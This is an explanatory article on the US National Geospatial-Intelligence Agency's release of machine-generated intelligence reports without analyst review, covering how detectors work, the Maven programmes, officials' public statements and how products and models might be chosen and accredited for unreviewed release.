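# Machine-generated intelligence reports without analyst review at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

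## How an image becomes an intelligence report

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the US government agency that produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is information about activity and features on Earth drawn from imagery and other location data. Its analysts study images from satellites, aircraft and other sources and tell military commanders and political leaders what they show, such as a ship that has left port, a missile launcher under netting or a new runway. Traditionally, a person looked at the image before anyone read a report about it. In 2025, NGA's director said that the agency was sending out some reports that no human had worked on.

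### NGA and its two lines of authority

In *Transforming Terrain*, a public Council on Foreign Relations conversation in late 2024, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the agency had about 16,000 staff. Most work in northern Virginia and St. Louis. Up to 1,500 work alongside the people they serve, many of them at combatant commands, the US military headquarters that each cover a region, as Central Command does, or a function such as space. A typical command has 80 to 100 NGA staff, who can help its commander without asking Whitworth's permission. He summed up the agency's mission as targeting, warning and safety (meaning safe navigation). NGA's guide to its capabilities lists its consumers as national policymakers, warfighters and first responders to disasters.

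That mixture of readers explains why the agency answers to both the Secretary of Defense and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Congress created it in 1996 as the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, by combining the Defense Mapping Agency, the Central Imagery Office and the CIA's photographic interpretation centre, and gave it its present name in 2003. In findings recorded in the notes to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, Congress reasoned that a single imagery agency should work under the Secretary of Defense but serve national intelligence customers according to the priorities of the Director of Central Intelligence. The director of national intelligence has since taken over that role. Under *Title 50*, NGA must also support the State Department and other civilian departments, and the director of national intelligence sets the collection priorities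 for that work. Whitworth said that he took guidance from the intelligence director and that the paychecks came from the Pentagon.

Congress also requires, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, that the agency's intelligence be "timely, relevant, and accurate". This requirement applies to the product and does not specify who or what writes it. An analyst's check takes time and, when it works, improves accuracy, so dropping the check trades accuracy for timeliness.

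### From request to report

Suppose a combatant command wants to know whether a battery of air-defence vehicles is still at its base. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017) describes the process for answering such questions as a set of activities that staff may run in parallel or sometimes skip. First, a small team at the command, the GEOINT cell, searches existing holdings for an image that already answers the question. If there is none, the team sends a collection manager a request specifying the place, the resolution and how often to look. Managers weigh it against other requests, and for national satellites the director of national intelligence has authority to approve requirements and settle conflicts between them. A person can reject the request or send it back at any of these stages.

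The satellite then takes the picture, and ground systems convert the raw data into a usable image, with varying amounts of automation. The next step is to search the image for objects, which analysts once did entirely by eye. Where NGA uses computer vision, software marks each suspected object with a box and a label. Each mark is a detection, a claim that an object of a given class is present at a given place in the image. The analyst accepts each detection, corrects its label (for example, from launcher to fuel truck) or rejects it, which is the most literal form of per-item confirmation.

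Somebody still has to interpret the image and turn the six boxes into an answer to the commander's question: six launchers are present, two fewer than last week, and the crews have taken the covers off. This step is called exploitation, and the Joint Chiefs divide it into three phases by urgency. The first phase answers immediate questions within 24 hours. The second takes one to seven days and can draw on several kinds of intelligence. The third produces long studies and has no time limit. A short factual message about six vehicles belongs to the first phase, where an hour's delay does the most harm.

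The analyst's decisions here are harder to see than a click on a box. In NGA's *GEOINT Professional Certification Imagery Analysis* (2025), the syllabus for a certification exam, interpretation counts for only 28 percent of the exam. The rest covers requesting collection, researching older reports and other sources, and making the product. The syllabus requires analysts to understand how image quality, the type of sensor and an adversary's behaviour can spoil an assessment. An analyst who suspects decoys or sees haze over half the base can decline to give a count. One who remembers that the unit exercises every autumn can keep an empty parking area from being reported as a warning of war.

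The analyst then records the finding in a database and drafts a text report or an annotated graphic. The finished forms listed in an NGA records schedule include the First Look, the Intelligence Brief and the Intelligence Report. The analyst chooses how firmly to word the claim and which other sources to cite, and applies the rules on who may see the report. Increasingly, analysts also enter structured observations, which record what they see in fixed data fields instead of free prose. This matters for automation because software can turn a row of fields into a sentence far more easily than it can reproduce an analyst's reasoning.

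A second person may read the draft before publication, though there is little public evidence of this step at NGA. The Joint Chiefs list no separate review between production and dissemination, and their evaluation stage comes afterwards, as feedback from users. The clearest evidence is an advertisement on ClearanceJobs, a site for jobs that need a security clearance, for a senior imagery analyst to check finished NGA products "prior to publication" against Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, the rules on analytic standards and on sourcing. The advertisement doesn't name the employer and also mentions reviews after production, so it shows that the agency wants such checks but not how many reports get one. A hurried first-phase message may well have been sent after only one analyst had checked it.

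Dissemination, the sending of the finished product, was partly automatic long before the current wave of AI. Producers push reports to readers who have registered a standing interest in a region or type of product, and other readers pull them from databases. More recently, software has also begun to determine what a report contains and when it goes out.

### How a detector works

The detectors are computer-vision models, which learn what an object such as a launcher looks like from examples rather than written rules. People draw boxes around objects in many images and name what each box holds. During training, the software predicts boxes for the same images, measures how far its predictions are from the human labels, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. Whitworth described labelling as the way analysts with thirty or forty years of experience share what they know with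 the model. Labelling is expensive, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on the agency's programmes, reports a plan to buy more than $700 million of it. A model trained this way is limited by its examples, so if every labelled launcher stood on sand, it may miss a launcher in snow.

Given a new image, the model returns candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score reflects how strongly the pixels match what the model learned to associate with that class. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the box is correct. Boxes that score 0.9 may be correct nine times in ten or much less often, and the only way to find out is to test the model on images whose contents are known.

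Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the system reports every box that scores above it and discards the rest. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects present that the system detects. Raising the threshold usually improves precision because it removes weak guesses, but it lowers recall because some of those guesses were real launchers. The right threshold depends on the purpose. A commander worried about a surprise attack will tolerate more false alarms than someone choosing targets would.

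How likely a report is to be true also depends on the base rate, the share of examined locations that contain the object. Whitworth illustrated the problem by comparing satellite work with airport face recognition. The traveller stands in front of the camera on purpose and fills about 80 percent of its view. NGA looks for objects that fill, by his deliberately inexact figure, two hundred-thousandths of a percent of the view, and an adversary may be hiding them. When almost every location is empty, the detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to find something real. A model that performs well on test images full of launchers can therefore produce mostly false reports over open desert.

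When an analyst checks each box, an operator can set a low threshold to miss fewer real objects, because the analyst removes the false detections. Without the analyst, setting the threshold is the last human decision about what goes out, and it is made once, before anyone has seen the images. Removing review can also affect the models over time. NGA wants analysts' feedback to improve its models, and each box that an analyst corrects can serve as a new training example. Without review, the agency loses those corrections unless it collects them some other way.

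### NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System

Most accounts of NGA's use of AI mention two things with similar names, NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System. NGA Maven is the agency's programme for running computer vision on satellite and drone imagery to produce detections. The Maven Smart System is software, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that shows commanders and their staffs data from many sources, including NGA Maven's detections, on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count of 179 data sources in Central Command's version in 2024.

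Both grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had been recording more video than the military had analysts to watch, and the project's first job was to have software watch some of it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards. In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took the Smart System's licences and text-based functions, and NGA took the geospatial side, including the production of computer-vision models. NGA says it took over its share in January 2023. According to Whitworth, it took the agency less than a year to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that oversight of the Smart System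 move entirely to the digital office.

Even insiders use the names interchangeably. Asked in 2024 whether Maven was the AI product behind NGA's computer vision, Whitworth called it "a graphical user interface and ultimately a decision process", which fits the Smart System better than the programme his agency ran. The difference matters when working out what has gone unreviewed. A yellow box on a Smart System screen is a detection, and CSIS says analysts are still responsible for validating such labels, which the interface lets them do quickly. Command staff may therefore see a box before anyone has confirmed it, and confirm it themselves. A report, by contrast, is a finished statement, and its reader may have no image to check it against.

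### Three arrangements of human involvement

People can be involved with machine output in three ways, which differ in what happens to an item when the person on duty does nothing. With per-item confirmation, each detection or report waits until a person accepts or rejects it. With a supervised stream, items go out unless the supervisor intervenes. The supervisor watches the overall flow, looks at samples or alarms, and can pull an item or stop everything, but most items pass without anyone considering them individually. In the third arrangement, software produces and sends the report, and nobody has the job of stopping it before it reaches the reader. People still choose the model and the threshold beforehand, and may audit the reports later.

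The second and third can look identical to the reader. A report that a busy supervisor failed to check has had no more individual scrutiny than one that never had a supervisor. Supervision adds the chance of catching a fault that affects many items at once, such as a sudden surge in reports of launchers in a country that has none.

Engineers often speak of a human in, on or out of the loop, but the phrase doesn't specify which decision the human controls. Whitworth insisted in 2024 that accountability stays with a commander and that the Maven Smart System is an aid to decisions and "not a decision-maker". He was talking about decisions to act, above all to strike. Releasing a report is a separate decision, made earlier and usually by someone else, so a commander can have full control over whether to act even when no person decides whether to release the report.

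Human involvement can also vary between steps in making a single product. A detector may run with no one watching while an analyst still writes every report that draws on it. NGA has worked that way without calling the result machine-generated. For a whole report to go out with no person acting on it, software has to find the objects, interpret the image, write the text and release the report. A separate NGA programme, ASPEN, covers all of those steps. It is a five-year overhaul of the agency's production systems that began in May 2023, and it combines computer vision and structured observations with automated intelligence reporting. NGA says its purpose is to automate production from end to end so that analysts have time for work tailored to particular questions.

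## What agency leaders announced, and which products it covers

Vice Admiral Whitworth talked about automation at NGA in two speeches in 2025. On 21 May he gave the agency's keynote at the GEOINT Symposium in St. Louis, an annual conference for people who make, buy and sell geospatial intelligence. On 3 June he spoke at the AI+ Expo in Washington, where he said NGA was sending out intelligence that no person had worked on.

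### The May keynote

Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, called 2025 the agency's year of AI and said it had entered an "unchained phase". He mostly cited gains in speed. New software let NGA produce a map in 20 minutes instead of about two months, and the delay before NGA Maven's models returned their detections had improved by 80 percent in a year. NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. They used it through more than 35 tools belonging to the military services and combatant commands.

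He also mentioned two projects relevant to whether software could write a report. NGA was starting to train leading commercial models on its own archive of reporting. It was also running at least three tests of multimodal models, which work with images and text together and can put what a vision model finds into words. He did not say in the prepared speech that finished reports were reaching readers without an analyst's involvement. NGA's transcript ends before the questions he took afterwards, so he may have said more then.

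### The June remarks

There seems to be no public recording or transcript of the Expo talk, so the quotations here come from *‘No human hands’*, a Breaking Defense article by Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. published two days later. Whitworth said NGA had adopted a template that goes around every AI-generated product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT". He said these products had "not been touched by human hands" and were "100 percent machine-generated". He wanted combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

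Whitworth was describing current practice. Freedberg reported that the products were already circulating at the highest levels of government, and an NGA spokesperson told him how software fills in the label. Whitworth called the practice new but gave no start date, so we know only that NGA had begun by 3 June 2025.

It is less clear how much of each product the software made. Whitworth once described it more narrowly: "No human hands actually participate in that particular template and that particular dissemination." Taken literally, this covers only the label and the sending, so an analyst could still have interpreted the image. He also said that the label distinguishes machine dissemination from machine exploitation, which would serve little purpose if software always did both. So NGA probably labels some products that an analyst interpreted and software distributed, and others that software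 both interpreted and distributed. The "100 percent" remark is good evidence that fully automatic products exist, but nobody has said what share of the labelled products they make up.

The claim rests on one news report, but there is reason to take it seriously. The report quotes the head of the agency at length and in detail, speaking in public, and the spokesperson's answers are consistent with those remarks. However, a director at a technology conference has an incentive to make a new practice sound more complete than it is. A single labelled report, with the classified parts blacked out, would resolve much of the doubt, but the spokesperson said NGA could not release an image of the template or the full text of its disclosures.

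### How the claim changed in retelling

The first change, a small one, appeared in ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*, a trade-press summary of Freedberg's article. The summary kept the present tense but combined two of Whitworth's remarks, so NGA appears to put the template only on products that no human has touched. In Freedberg's fuller account, the label also covers products that software only partly made.

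Michael Hirsh made a larger change in a Politico Magazine article about AI and nuclear war, published on 2 September 2025. He wrote that Maven "will begin" sending machine-generated intelligence to commanders, which presented an existing practice as a plan. He also named Maven as the sender, although the remarks Freedberg quoted were about NGA's products in general. Freedberg mentioned Maven as background, and described letting AI generate a final product for readers outside the agency as a step further.

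An online encyclopedia entry that cites Hirsh gave June 2026 as the start date and added that the reports would rely on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hirsh's article does not connect the reports with language models. The June 2026 date is a year after Whitworth described the products as already in use, and may be a garbled version of the month he spoke.

These differences affect what an outsider should ask for. Someone who believes the reports were due to start in mid-2026 will look for a launch announcement and a plan. But if the reports were already circulating by June 2025, NGA has had about a year and a half of output to check against later evidence, and it is more useful to ask for the results of that check.

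The mention of language models matters because they can add claims that the data doesn't support. If a detector counts five launchers where there are six, software that fills a fixed sentence from a data field will report five. A language model given the same field may also report five, but it can add that the unit is preparing to move. Public evidence doesn't settle which method NGA uses. In May, Whitworth mentioned training on past reports, which makes a language model plausible, but analysts already record structured observations, which would make fixed sentences easy to produce.

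The CSIS explainer on the Maven Smart System describes tools that let users ask a language model about documents and detections. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. That is close to what a summary report requires, but he was describing help for a human analyst. Another function handles disclosure to allies and can automatically send releasable products to partner networks, but automatic sending doesn't show who wrote the products.

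### Which products the announcement covers

NGA does not appear to have published a list of the products covered. Whitworth named no product, region or type of object in the remarks that Freedberg quoted. On its AI web page, NGA says its primary goal is better data and models that will generate "high-quality and useful detections and reports". This confirms that the agency wants software to produce reports as well as draw boxes on images, but not which reports software already produces.

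The public record has more detail on other automated work at NGA, which is distinct from the machine-generated intelligence reports. In the largest example, the agency's Office of Geography made 7,500 new maps covering all of Latin America to support its work on the US southern border. Whitworth said the old process would have taken seven and a half years and the new one took a little over seven and a half weeks. He did not say whether anyone inspected each map, but nine people working ordinary weeks could have done so in that time if they spent 20 minutes on each, or 2,500 hours in total. General maps also differ from intelligence reports because they mostly show features, such as roads and rivers, that stay put for years. That leaves time to find and fix a mistake, whereas a report that six launchers left their base last night may lead to action within hours.

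The second example is S-MAPS, a system that has cut the time NGA's Maritime Safety Office spends processing and preparing broadcasts for ships by about 65 percent. Whitworth said the office was sorting 1,100 automated messages a day into categories, that data-entry errors had fallen by 35 percent and that analysts were learning the work faster. The 1,100 figure is for messages categorized, not warnings issued. People are still doing the work, since the office counts data-entry errors and trains new analysts. Whitworth did not say how many broadcasts go out without a person approving them.

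A third system, Analyst Assisted Safety of Navigation (A2SoN), gathers material on ports from commercial imagery, notices to mariners, periodicals and port websites, and identifies features and events in it. It has cut data preparation time by 90 percent. Whitworth presented it as a way for analysts to judge the state of a port faster and more accurately.

None of these is documented as going out unreviewed. He also may not have meant the maritime products in June, since in the same talk he named navigation safety, along with targeting and warning, as work where a human may need to double-check the model. He may have meant an automated map, which could fairly be labeled machine-generated, but he did not mention one in the published quotations.

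Detections are another candidate. Whitworth said in May that NGA gets millions of them a day. At five seconds each, checking one million would take about 174 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Checking them all would take several times that many analysts every day, so a large share are probably never individually reviewed by a person. But detections are still less than what he announced, which was finished products whose readers include the president.

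The best evidence about finished reports comes from a year later and points to automatic distribution. USGIF's *Mission Focus* covers a July 2026 event held by the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation, a professional body for the field. At the event, Gina Hurtado, who manages ASPEN, NGA's overhaul of its production systems, described a system that the agency had recently deployed. An analyst produces a report once, and the software then converts it into every other format and sends it through every channel. Whitworth's label would show this combination of human interpretation and machine distribution. The system was too new in mid-2026 to be the one Whitworth had described the year before, but it shows how a product can carry the word "machine-generated" and still contain an analyst's judgement.

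Hurtado also said that NGA and similar organisations were generating far more detections than analysts could validate. She proposed having a second model check the first, with analysts reviewing only the higher-confidence results. NGA would not have this bottleneck if it had already stopped reviewing detections altogether, so unreviewed products were probably still an exception in 2026, limited to certain kinds of item.

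The machine-generated products are most likely short, repetitive reports, though this is an inference from how the agency produces its reports, and no NGA official has publicly confirmed it. A count of aircraft at an airfield that satellites photograph every day, for example, needs only a few data fields, and software can compare it with the previous day's count without having to determine why it changed. NGA could make such reports under its ASPEN programme, which includes automated intelligence reporting. It is unclear whether assessments that explain an adversary's intentions are also covered.

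### What agency leaders added in 2026

Whitworth left NGA in November 2025 and Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp took over. At the May 2026 symposium in Denver, she said the agency was finalising a framework for becoming an "AI first organization". According to *The NGA is preparing a formal roadmap for artificial intelligence*, a short secondary report from Developments Today, the framework would cover five areas: the use of AI across the intelligence cycle, business operations, acquisition, partnerships and AI governance. The intelligence cycle runs from collection to dissemination, so the first area is broad enough to include unreviewed reports. Rules on who may release them would fit most naturally under governance. Bredenkamp promised to make the document available soon. Any list of products, or rule for choosing them, would probably be in the parts on the intelligence cycle and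 governance.

The agency also changed how it buys AI. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that NGA had set up a Rapid Capabilities Office to cut purchasing times from years to weeks, and that the agency believed it lacked both the time and the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch. Any language model NGA uses to write reports will therefore probably be a company's product adapted to the agency's data.

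Chris Parrett, who directs the new office, gave the fullest description of what "AI first" would mean for a report. According to USGIF's summary of his talk at the July event, an analyst would submit one request, and software would find and prepare the relevant data, assist with the analysis and validation, and generate reports in several formats. The analyst would stay responsible for the judgement. Panelists at the same event said that one analyst could responsibly oversee dozens, hundreds or more than a thousand processes at once.

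Whitworth described products that nobody had touched, whereas Parrett described an analyst in charge of products that software mostly makes. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because an analyst overseeing a thousand processes in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each, even without breaks, and would have to let most of them run without looking. Parrett and the panelists were describing a goal, though, and their remarks are not evidence that any NGA analyst oversees that many processes today.

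Nobody has published the number of machine-generated reports or of the people who read them. Two figures from Whitworth's 2025 keynote are related but don't measure either number. He said the rate of key publications with Cabinet-level readers had risen nearly eightfold over three years, which he attributed to the work's timeliness and relevance and to world events. He didn't separate machine-made products from the rest. He also said NGA Maven had 20,000 users, and Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) repeated this in its report on the keynote. CSIS gives a figure of more than 20,000 for the Maven Smart System in the same month and estimates about 80,000 by mid-2026, relying on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Whichever system the 20,000 users belong to, the figure counts people with access to a tool, not people who receive unreviewed reports.

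### Which part of Maven moved to the Pentagon's AI office

The other change in 2026 concerned the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for commanders. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a four-page memo about the system. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes the memo's central instruction to move the system's administration, oversight, support and related responsibilities from NGA to a programme office inside the Chief Digital and AI Office. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.) Feinberg allowed 30 days to transfer oversight and set a deadline of the end of September for making the system its own programme of record, a status that NGA's part of Maven already had.

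NGA had supplied the authorizing official for the Smart System, the person who formally accepts the security risk of running it on government networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that Feinberg transferred this duty, for both the system and the commercial cloud service it runs on, to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. He also moved the system's contracts to an existing Army agreement.

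NGA Maven appears to have stayed at the agency. Every transfer instruction quoted from the memo concerns the Smart System, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), based on a copy of the memo seen by Bloomberg, also identifies Palantir's software as its subject. Manson, whose book on Project Maven draws on more than 200 interviews, told DefenseScoop that the memo as written would in theory change nothing for NGA's Maven, but that she planned to check. NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer on security grounds. The evidence therefore does not support accounts that "Project Maven" as a whole left the agency.

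Cameron Stanley, who heads the digital office, has since listed the Smart System among his flagship teams in testimony to a House subcommittee (Stanley, 2026). In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) noted a budget request of more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the system. By September all the combatant commands were using it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that the system's uses had spread to logistics, supply chains and budget data.

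NGA still produces intelligence reports after the transfer. Nothing published about the memo mentions ASPEN or the agency's authority to release its own products, so NGA is presumably still responsible for sending a report without review. But it now has less control over one of the main screens on which commanders see its work. NGA may need an outside office's help to keep a warning label attached to a report there, or to withdraw a report that proves wrong.

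In September 2024, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA announced in DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) that they would assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven. They finished in February 2026. The public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) lists one recommendation, which is still open. The whole report is classified, including the text of the recommendation, and DoD OIG offers no redacted version. The inspectors general set their objective nine months before Whitworth's remarks at the Expo, so even the full report might contain little about intelligence reports that no one reviews.

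## Deciding which products and models can go out unreviewed

NGA has published no rule for choosing which reports to send without review. Any such rule has to consider how much harm an error in the product would do, whether anyone could catch it in time, how often the model is wrong, and in what conditions. The product and the model both have to be suitable. Nominating targets without review would be unsafe even with an excellent detector, and a harmless product is still of little use if half of what it reports is false.

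### The case for speed and volume

Much of the case for skipping review rests on the amount of imagery. NGA expects the amount of available GEOINT data to triple over the next decade. Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency already kept more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud, more than any other intelligence or combat support agency. The workforce does not seem to be growing to match. NGA's deputy director told a House subcommittee that the agency had over 15,000 people (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*), roughly the figure Whitworth gave in late 2024.

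If the supply of images triples and analysts keep looking at the same number each day, the share they see falls by two-thirds. Suppose satellites photograph 90 airfields a day and analysts have time for 30. For the other 60, the choice is between a machine-made count and no count. A reader who knows that the count may be wrong can still use it to decide where to look next.

Whitworth and Markham have both cited 80 percent improvements in NGA's speed, but they were referring to different things. Whitworth meant the time NGA Maven's models take to process imagery. Markham meant the time it takes to find an object of interest, which combatant commands said had fallen by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Neither figure covers the whole wait from image to finished report. If a model takes ten minutes and its results then sit in an analyst's queue for three hours, making the model 80 percent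 faster saves eight minutes out of 190, while taking the analyst out saves three hours. As models get faster, human review makes up more of the remaining delay, and the pressure to drop it grows.

Some of the gain is available without dropping analyst review. Markham testified that automated tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 percent of basic analytic work, which frees people for harder questions. According to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, he said in May 2026 that the agency wanted to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours, so they could pass it on quickly. In both cases analysts stay involved and work faster. The case for unreviewed release therefore rests on any further time savings or coverage that these tools can't provide with analysts in place.

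### What to weigh about a product

The harm from a false report depends on what the reader would do after believing it. A planner may do nothing in response to a report that counts one bomber too many, but a pilot may destroy a truck that a report misidentifies as a launcher.

Having an analyst accept or reject each box the model draws adds delay and does little to catch objects the model missed. A missed launcher has no box, so the analyst will notice it only by searching the whole image again. If misses are the main danger, NGA can lower the model's detection threshold or have a person search the image.

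The decision also depends on how long the reader has before acting, compared with how long a review takes, including the wait for an analyst. If an image arrives at midnight and the commander's staff meet at eight, an unreviewed report sent at two minutes past midnight is no more useful than a reviewed one sent at three. When a report is urgent, moving it to the front of the analyst's queue may save enough time to review it.

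Some readers can check a report for themselves. They need either the image, the skill to read it and a few spare minutes, or another source such as their own drone. A brigade's intelligence staff may have all of these, but the president and the captain of a ship approaching a shoal at night don't.

Finally, some actions are easier to undo than others. A planner can correct yesterday's count, and a ship that takes a needless detour loses some fuel and a few hours. Nobody can undo a strike, and a government that has publicly accused another of moving missiles will find it hard to retract the accusation.

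The safer approach is to first rule out any product that could lead to irreversible harm before someone able to check it does so. For the rest, NGA can weigh the errors against the time and coverage gained. Combining errors and gains into a single score for every product would be a mistake, because a large enough saving in time could then outweigh a wrongful killing.

The approval also has to cover how people will use a report, since its name may not make this clear. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, describes messages that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine in 2022. The messages gave the locations of things that Ukraine might strike, but the Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States had joined the war. An aircraft count can also become targeting information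 if it reaches someone planning to bomb the airfield. NGA could limit each unreviewed product to named readers and uses, and require a human check before anyone uses it for something else.

### Four products compared

The table applies these criteria to four kinds of product. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and NGA has not published its own.

| | Routine aircraft count | Warning of unusual activity | Target nomination | Navigation notice |
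|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if false | An error in a trend | Forces on alert for nothing | A strike on the wrong people | A needless detour |
| Harm if something is missed | A movement noticed late | A surprise attack | An enemy weapon survives | A grounding or a crash |
| Time before the reader acts | Usually a day or more | Minutes to hours | Minutes to days | Minutes to weeks |
| Can the reader check it? | Usually, from the image | Analysts can, leaders can't | Only in part | Rarely |
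| Can the reader undo the action? | Yes | Partly | No | A detour, yes |
| Send without review? | Yes, unless the count is surprising | To analysts only | No | New hazards only |

The main benefit of sending out aircraft counts unreviewed is coverage of airfields that nobody would otherwise have looked at. Speed matters less, since readers of these counts are seldom in a hurry. If the software found 14 bombers yesterday and wrongly finds 13 today, it may correct the error with the next image. If it finds four, either ten bombers have left, which readers need to know, or cloud is covering the parking area, and a person should find out which before the report goes out. The software can hold any count outside the past month's range for review. This won't catch every error, because if an adversary replaces the bombers with decoys, the software will still count 14. Analysts therefore also need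 to check some of the counts that fall within the range.

Whether a warning can go out unreviewed depends on who receives it. An alert that directs a watch officer to a particular base can go out at once, because its purpose is to get a person to look. A message to the president that a country is preparing to attack should be reviewed first, because it is an interpretation. Software can measure how far activity departs from the usual pattern, but the same departure may mean an exercise, a flood or a war. Human review can be quick, because NGA monitors events around the clock and its National GEOINT Operations Center assesses newly arrived intelligence for release to leaders and commanders. If even a few minutes matter, NGA can send the alert and its image straight to a command's own watch officers and follow it with a reviewed assessment.

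Target nominations fail the test for release without review because a mistake could cause irreversible harm. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), Whitworth said that a wrong identification might end in an apology on behalf of the nation or an alliance. He later told The Cipher Brief that he looked for several overlapping sources before treating an identification as certain. Two detectors analyzing the same photograph wouldn't meet that standard, since the same decoy could fool both.

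Volume is a weaker reason to skip review of targets than it may seem. By Kraus's account, the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 267 points of interest on its busiest day, about one every five minutes. A small team could have examined them all. Review would be harder at the pace the Army now wants. Via Satellite (2024), drawing on a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a goal of choosing or dismissing a thousand targets in an hour. The corps has run its targeting with a cell of 20 people, who would each have 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally. That is enough time for a look but not for much research. But the Army set this goal itself and could lower it if the checks suffered.

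Adding a navigation notice is much safer than removing one, because ships will go around a wreck that software reports by mistake but may hit a real one if software wrongly cancels the notice about it. NGA could let software issue provisional warnings of new hazards, have someone on its 24-hour maritime watch desk review them soon afterwards, and require a person's approval before any notice is cancelled. Warnings to aircraft need more caution because a sudden diversion can itself be dangerous. NGA is also the only government supplier of flight information to US military aviators, so pilots have no other official source to check it against.

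### Whitworth's reservation

Whitworth raised a similar concern in his June 2025 Expo talk, where Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that in "a situation like targeting, like warning, like the safety of navigation" a human may need to double-check the model. Taken strictly, this would leave very little to send out unreviewed, perhaps only general maps and background counts, because he summed up the agency's entire mission as targeting, warning and safety.

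But he said "may", and he was talking about situations, so some products within each mission could still go out unreviewed. On targeting, the criteria above lead to a firmer conclusion than his. On warning and navigation, they allow somewhat more automation than a strict reading of his statement would, because alerts to analysts and notices of new hazards can go out without review. They also require a check when a routine count suddenly changes, a case he didn't mention.

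His successor, Bredenkamp, has been less specific. She said in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) that humans would stay in the loop on the decisions that matter most. She didn't list those decisions, and they may not include releasing a report.

Whitworth also spoke of the model being "humble enough" to accept a human check. In practice, the software would need a rule for which items to hold for an analyst. Holding only items with low confidence scores could miss errors, because detectors can give high scores to wrong answers when an image is unlike anything in their training data. A better rule would also use information from outside the detector, such as the cloud cover, the type of sensor, the angle of the sun and the difference from the previous count. People would have to set limits for these factors in advance and test whether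 the limits hold back the right items.

### How NGA accredits a model

In August 2024, Whitworth announced a pilot of NGA's scheme for approving models, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM, pronounced "A-game"). Federal News Network's *NGA launches 700m data labeling competition* (2024) reports that his reasons included following the laws of armed conflict, especially the duty to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, Anna Rubinstein, the agency's first chief of responsible AI, described a more practical need for people to understand where a model would succeed or fail, so that they would know where to look for problems.

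NGA has not published the full procedure, but officials have described its main parts. The first is a review of how the developers built and tested the model. In its launch announcement, NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of those procedures. For a launcher detector, a reviewer would presumably ask where the training images came from, who labelled them and whether the developers kept the test images separate. In its later capabilities guide, the agency goes further and promises to test, evaluate, validate and certify the models themselves. It is unclear whether NGA tests every model on its own hidden images or relies partly on the developers' results. Hidden images give much stronger evidence, because developers can't tune a model to images they have never seen.

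The developers' findings go into a model card, a short document that normally sets out what a model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performed and where it is likely to fail. Whitworth said NGA had established criteria for its own version, but the agency hasn't released the criteria or a completed card. A useful card for the launcher detector would give precision and recall separately for each sensor and type of terrain, at the threshold NGA intends to use, because a commander in the Arctic could learn very little from a single overall score.

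NGA then assigns one of four levels of accreditation. According to NGA's guide, the level depends on the mission or use and on how autonomous the model is. This appears to be a change, because when Whitworth introduced the scheme, he told reporters that it would judge models by their maturity and that "we're not addressing autonomy necessarily". The newer approach suits unreviewed reports better, since a model that an analyst supervises needn't be as reliable as one that works alone. NGA has not published definitions of the four levels, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them allows a report to go out unreviewed.

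By 21 May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by another US intelligence organisation. Whitworth did not give the models' names, levels, object types or test results. Two weeks later he described the machine-generated products already in circulation, but nothing published shows whether they depend on either model.

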